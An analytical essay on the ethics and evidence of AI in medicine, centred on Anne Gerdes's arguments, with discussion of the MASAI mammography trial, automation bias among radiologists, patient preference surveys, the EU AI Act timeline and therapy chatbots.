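These results weaken the case for approving a system on its accuracy alone. They are less of a problem for the position of Ghassemi and her colleagues, who asked for evidence that patients do better, because a trial that follows patients includes the effects of any mistakes doctors make with the AI. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still improves patients' outcomes in use, those outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

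Breast cancer screening now has such a trial, MASAI, in which researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted examinations for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Gerdes cites the 2023 safety analysis, in which Lång and colleagues reported 44.3% less screen-reading work and judged the procedure safe. In a later analysis, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers without a rise in false positives, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*.

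Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some of the extra ones may never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one, or within two years of the last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

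| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 82 women had interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers wanted to rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI lowers the rate, although some coverage reported a 12% reduction. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the gain did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

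MASAI is strong evidence that an opaque system can work safely in a real screening programme. However, AJMC (2026) lists as limits that the trial took place in one country, covered one screening round and did not record ethnicity. The trial therefore can't show whether the AI works equally well for every ethnic group, which Ghassemi and her colleagues would want to know. It also didn't compare AI with and without explanations, so it didn't test Gerdes's third requirement.

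The trial also illustrates her warning that enthusiasm for AI tends to get ahead of validation. The first women joined in April 2021 and the main result appeared in January 2026, but the Region of Southern Denmark had planned to start using AI before that result. By Gerdes's standard, the region would need to validate the system on site in any case.

Gerdes's rule about stakes fits screening poorly. A missed cancer can kill, so the rule seems to require an explanation whenever the AI sends a woman's images to one radiologist instead of two, but it is hard to see how the woman would use that explanation. Holm's condition works better here, because a woman has to weigh her own values when she chooses a treatment but not when a hospital assigns radiologists to her images.

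Buijsman would avoid the problem by changing what the AI does. Zhang and colleagues built a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to clinicians. They can then explain their decision by the test results, without mentioning the AI. Similarly, a system for breast cancer could point out which tests would best distinguish between the treatments, and the surgeon and patient could decide once they had the results. This seems a better answer to the breast cancer case than an approximate explanation of a ranking. It won't help where the AI is valuable because it makes the decision itself, as with the knee algorithm. Buijsman's example of an insurer is useful there. The insurer's AI may approve claims by itself, but an employee examines every claim before the company rejects it. The knee algorithm does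 nearly the reverse, since it can turn a patient away from a scan before anyone has reviewed the case, though the patient then sees a clinician.

### Who checks the system for the patient

If patients can't assess an AI system, someone has to do it for them. Gerdes thinks Ploug and Holm's questions are largely for the people who decide what a hospital uses, and she helped write a tool for them. MAS-AI, published in 2022, is meant for medical directors, procurement bodies and others, and covers nine domains: the health problem and the application; technology; ethics; law; safety; clinical effects; economics; organisation; and the patient's perspective. She and her co-authors also recommend that the assessment team include people sceptical of the product, to counter hype.

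Gerdes and her co-authors tested whether people outside the original Danish group found these topics important in *Validity and transferability of Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence* (Fasterholdt, Schrøder and colleagues, 2026). At four workshops, 27 participants in Denmark, 33 in Canada and 35 in Italy rated each topic from 0 to 3. A domain passed if at least 70% of a country's participants rated it moderately or highly important, and all nine domains passed in all three countries. In Italy, 5 of the 38 subtopics fell below 70%. Equity and the translation of legal requirements into software features were lowest at 63%, while patients' willingness and satisfaction reached 69%.

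Agreement of this kind is easy to reach, because participants could call everything important and never had to choose between, say, more validation and more transparency. The organisers recruited whoever was available and couldn't separate the answers of decision-makers from those of experts or patients. The study also did not test whether hospitals that use MAS-AI make better decisions. Still, the Italian scores bear on Gerdes's disagreement with Ploug and Holm. Fasterholdt and colleagues think the low ratings for equity and patients' wishes probably reflect the many engineers and lawyers in that workshop. If experts can rate these concerns that low, patients have some reason to keep a right to ask for themselves.

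### What the AI Act requires

European law will require less than Gerdes does. Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (professional users such as hospitals) "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. Providers must also supply clear and complete instructions for use, but the article does not specify how much explanation is needed or require anyone to explain an output to a patient.

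The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the deadline for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education is 2 December 2027. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

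Medical devices may be exempted from most of the AI Act before then. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a reform of the rules for devices, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients.

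## Trust, patient choice and physicians' judgment

Even a carefully tested AI system benefits patients only if doctors follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In her 2025 article, Gerdes examines how AI affects the patient, who has to choose a treatment, and the physician, who has to notice the system's mistakes.

### Trust and calibrated trust

Trusting a system means relying on it when a mistake would have bad consequences. Trust is calibrated when people rely on the system exactly as much as its reliability warrants. Suppose a program reads sharp X-rays correctly 95% of the time and blurred ones 60% of the time. If one image in seven is blurred, the program is right 90% of the time overall. A doctor who knows only that figure will trust the program far too much on blurred images and slightly too little on sharp ones.

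Explanations might help the physician tell such cases apart, and Gerdes also wants them for the patient's sake. Citing Lorenzini and colleagues, she warns of a "double paternalism" in which the physician follows a recommendation that the physician can't understand, and the patient then follows the physician.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) borrow Jacovi and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust, which fits Gerdes's position well. People's trust in a system is intrinsic when its reasoning matches what they expect of good reasoning, and extrinsic when they have watched it perform well or know that someone has tested it properly. Gerdes's post hoc explanations could support intrinsic trust, and her validation requirement supports extrinsic trust. Philosophers disagree about whether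 a good record alone can justify trust in an AI that nobody can explain. Baron thinks it can, and Fan thinks opacity rules such trust out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

### What Danes want from medical AI

Gerdes cites two Danish surveys as evidence that people want explanations. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, gave 1,027 adults twelve choices, each between three imaginary uses of AI in a hospital, with the option of picking none. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each of six features mattered. The physician's final responsibility mattered most, with 46.8% of the total weight, followed by explanation (27.3%), testing for discrimination (14.8%) and performance (6.6%).

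Every system in the survey was at least as good as a physician, because the researchers assumed that hospitals wouldn't introduce a worse one. In this kind of survey, a feature's weight depends on how far apart the options are, and Ploug and colleagues say that including worse systems would likely have changed the result. The result therefore doesn't show that Danes hardly care about accuracy.

The survey's figures for explanation support Gerdes's position less than they seem to. On its preference scale, respondents valued an explanation as good as a physician's 1.94 points above no explanation, but valued a worse one only 0.57 points above none. If an approximate post hoc explanation counts as worse than a physician's, respondents wanted considerably more than Gerdes offers. She could answer that physicians' own explanations are also incomplete, but the survey can't show how respondents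 would have classed an approximate explanation.

Holm, Ploug and colleagues (2023), in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, asked 643 Danes whether five safeguards were important to them, on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree). Having a human who can explain the decision scored 1.49 for medical diagnosis and 1.78 for a parking ticket. This fits Gerdes's rule that the demand for explanation rises with the stakes, but the difference is small, and people apparently want an explanation for a parking ticket too. Respondents could rate every safeguard as important, so the survey doesn't show what they would give up.

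People can answer quite differently when they have to choose between accuracy and explainability. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study of British citizens' juries in which 86–92% preferred accuracy in healthcare, while the preference was reversed in criminal justice. The same article cites a survey of dermatology patients who gave explainability somewhat more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). Public opinion therefore supports Gerdes on keeping a physician in charge, but it only weakly supports requiring explanations when they reduce accuracy.

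Gerdes thinks these preferences may change, and patients might one day prefer an accurate AI to a physician they trust. Holm and colleagues doubt that a new generation or more knowledge will make much difference, because even young and knowledgeable respondents strongly wanted the safeguards. People who know more about AI do seem more positive about it, but a patient can welcome AI and still want a doctor to take responsibility for it. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 79.7% of self-described AI experts were positive about facilities that use AI in diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of people who said they knew nothing about it.

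### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested this online with 196 people. All compared two programs for reading handwritten digits. One scored 99% on a first test and 80% on a second, and the other scored 95% and 90%. The plain percentages already helped somewhat, since participants trusted the steadier program more. This was sensible because a large drop suggests that a program has memorised its examples.

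A group of 100 participants also saw a map of the images on which a program was certain or uncertain, with examples. When they compared two programs with the same accuracy, they put more trust in the one with fewer uncertain images, as the researchers had expected. But they didn't rate the map as more satisfying or trustworthy than the other group rated percentages alone. Of the 85 who explained their choice, 36 had gone by the number of uncertain images. Another 29 had looked at the examples to see whether the "uncertain" digits were really hard to read. Of these two methods, only the second could expose a program that is confident and wrong. The experiment recorded only ratings, and nobody had to decide whether to overrule an output.

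Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in Odense, part of the Region of Southern Denmark's mental health services. People refer themselves to the clinic for online therapy. The model uses their questionnaire answers to estimate how likely each of four treatments is to be the right one. The treatments are for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. The psychologists thought aloud as they tried the model on invented patients.

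The physicians came to trust the model in stages. They worked out what it was doing, considered what could go wrong, and then decided to rely on it under certain conditions. Seeing uncertainty displayed as a shape, narrow for more certain estimates and wide for less certain ones, helped them trust it. They also liked seeing which answers counted for and against a treatment, since they reason that way themselves. But they would rely on the model only for low-risk work such as screening before the interview, with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk, and they wanted continuing data on how well it performed.

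This caution is sensible and close to what Gerdes recommends. But it doesn't show that their trust was calibrated, because the patients were invented and nobody could compare that trust with the model's real accuracy. Resemblance to a clinician's own reasoning is also a doubtful guide to accuracy. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, patients and clinicians said their trust would depend partly on whether the system agreed with clinicians' intuitions and whether colleagues already used it. If doctors trust a system only when it agrees with them, it can't help them correct their mistakes.

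### Who ranks the treatments

An AI can also influence a choice by the order in which it presents the options. Critics such as McDougall, and Debrabander and Mertes, object that a list of treatments ranked by AI threatens patients' autonomy because their values didn't determine the ranking. Gerdes concedes that the order may nudge patients, but argues that the nudge can be justified if it reflects what a rational person would consider to be in their own best interest. She adds that an unranked list can also threaten patients' autonomy by overwhelming them.

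Gerdes imagines a patient with a scrambled list of treatments who asks the physician whether B is better than C, then compares the better one with A, then with D, and so on. Gerdes doesn't count the comparisons, but this procedure takes four for five treatments and seven for eight, far fewer than the 10 and 28 possible pairs. That may still be too much for someone who has just learned that she has cancer, particularly if each comparison involves survival, side effects and months of treatment.

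Gerdes's example of a good ranking is XDECIDE, a cancer treatment system that uses a registry of patients' outcomes and published research. Human experts discuss the AI's ranking before a report goes to the patient and the oncologist, who can then each suggest a preferred treatment. Gerdes describes the patient as ranking "the pre-ranked options".

The trouble is that rational people can want different rankings. Take two invented treatments. With A, 90% of patients are alive after five years and 30% have lasting nerve damage in their hands. With B, 87% are alive and 5% have the damage. A program might score each treatment as

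score = survival − *v* × nerve damage,

where *v* says how bad the damage is compared with dying within five years. A scores 90 − 30*v* and B scores 87 − 5*v*, so B comes first whenever *v* is above 0.12. A pianist and a retired teacher could reasonably put *v* on different sides of that line. Someone has to choose *v* before the program can rank anything, and Gerdes doesn't say who.

Gerdes compares a ranked list with a scrambled one, but the program could also ask patients how much the side effects matter to them and rank the treatments accordingly. That would spare them the comparisons just as well, and it answers the objection about values. Few people can say in numbers how much they would mind nerve damage they have never had, so physicians would have to help them answer and show them whether a slightly different answer changes the order. Gerdes already wants physicians to help patients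 work out their preferences. Her reply succeeds against critics who would ban rankings altogether, but it doesn't address the case for rankings that patients can adjust.

### Practice, automation bias and deskilling

Gerdes's worry about physicians starts from Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in a particular situation, including what matters morally. She adds Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's view that experts rely on knowledge they gained through experience and can't fully put into words. Neither can be learned from a textbook; a radiologist, for example, learns what a normal breast looks like from thousands of normal images, which are the images a hospital would most like to hand over to AI.

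European guidelines require radiologists in breast screening programmes to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and Gerdes cites studies in which radiologists who read fewer performed worse. AI could push some radiologists below that minimum. If a hospital reduced reading by 44.3%, as in MASAI, and spread the reduction evenly, a radiologist would need to have been reading about 9,000 mammograms a year to stay above 5,000. The hospital could instead have fewer radiologists each read as many as before, but it would then train fewer people, and the remaining radiologists may see a higher share of difficult images.

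She also fears automation bias, in which people accept a system's wrong output despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

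| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Gerdes writes that the three groups did equally well whether or not the AI was right. That is true only of the middle column, though she does add that the very experienced overruled wrong suggestions more often. The actual figures help her argument. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right and more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong, so a hospital that monitors its staff mainly on routine cases might not notice that they are losing the skill it needs from them. (A system that was wrong 30% of the time would never get through validation, so the experiment says little about how often this would happen in practice.)

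Dratsch and colleagues suggest showing how confident the AI system is, explaining its outputs and making users responsible for their decisions. Gerdes objects that these measures work only if radiologists know enough to disagree with the system. If AI takes away the practice that builds their skill, human oversight will weaken just as hospitals come to depend on it.

When Gerdes wrote, most of her evidence for deskilling was indirect. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a more direct study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They counted only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

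If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to point things out. Gerdes describes a slightly different mechanism, in which doctors lose their routine cases, but these doctors were still doing every colonoscopy themselves. A minimum number of cases per year wouldn't stop them from relying on AI in this way. Regular sessions without AI might, and they would also let the hospital see whose skills were slipping.

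### The actuarial turn

Gerdes uses "actuarial turn" for a shift in which medical decisions depend on a patient's statistical risk group, as insurance premiums do, instead of on a physician's judgment of the whole patient. Suppose a program estimates that two people each have an 8% risk of a heart attack, and the rule is to prescribe a drug above 7%. An actuarial system would prescribe it to both, even if one is 50 and healthy and the other is 86, already takes nine medicines and mostly wants to stop feeling dizzy.

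A long-standing counterargument goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical rules in 1954. In later research, the rules have usually done at least as well, so a physician who adjusts the 8% by intuition will probably make it less accurate. Gerdes can accept this, because even if the risk is exactly 8% for both patients, the drug can still be wrong for one of them. But she doesn't distinguish clearly enough between decisions, where her warning is sound, and predictions, where it is much weaker.

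She also doubts that fully autonomous AI will outperform physicians on complex cases in the near future, and this part of her article has become outdated fastest. The systematic reviews she cites as evidence of poor validation date from 2020 and 2021. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system on 304 difficult cases published in a medical journal. It diagnosed 80% correctly, against an average of 20% for physicians, who weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague. The main MASAI results in 2026 provided the kind of randomized evidence she had found lacking, though radiologists still read the images in that trial. The Danish knee algorithm already decides on scans by itself.

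This evidence doesn't include a trial of autonomous AI on complex patients, and Gerdes would rightly ask for one. But the argument for physicians can no longer safely rely on AI being less accurate. Her other reason, that a treatment decision depends on what the patient wants from it, doesn't weaken as diagnosis improves.

### Chatbots as therapists

Gerdes is more critical of AI in mental health care. In September 2025 she presented a paper in Lisbon on generative AI chatbots as therapists and companions, weighing their benefits and risks partly in light of European law. She concludes in the abstract, in ETHICOMP's *Program for Thursday, September 18th* (2025), that they would be "ill-suited for therapeutic purposes" even if the ethical, epistemic and technical problems were solved. Replacing a therapist with a chatbot risks reducing therapy to using an algorithm to sort patients by risk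 and leaving less room for an authentic relationship based on trust.

Validation and explanation together can justify using an opaque system to read scans, but no amount of either would make a chatbot an acceptable replacement for a therapist. The difference makes sense if a patient's relationship with the therapist is part of the treatment, since patients don't need a relationship with a program that reads their X-rays.

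The abstract calls chatbots "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for language models that string words together by probability without understanding them. The phrase is badly out of date as a description of what current models can do, but Gerdes needs only the claim that a chatbot can't take part in the kind of relationship that therapy requires.

Some evidence supports Gerdes. Scholich and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose chatbots with therapists and found that the chatbots gave more suggestions and asked too little before giving advice. The researchers judged the chatbots unsuitable for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis. But a developer can train a chatbot to ask more questions, so this is a criticism of particular products, whereas Gerdes's objection is meant to apply to better ones too.

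In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot, and its results are harder to reconcile with Gerdes's view. The chatbot group's symptoms improved more than those of a waiting-list group, and participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Gerdes could say that a bond can feel real and still be misplaced, because the chatbot has no responsibility for the person and can't care what happens to them. That would be a failure of calibrated trust, and it would be serious for someone in danger. But it seems a weak reason to withhold a treatment that works from someone with milder symptoms who would otherwise wait months for help.

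However, the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues (2025), who reviewed about a hundred articles on the ethics of such chatbots, list that comparison among the questions that still need research. They also found that the literature underrepresents the views of the people affected. Gerdes's own earlier work suggests asking patients, including those on the waiting list, before deciding for them that only a human is acceptable.
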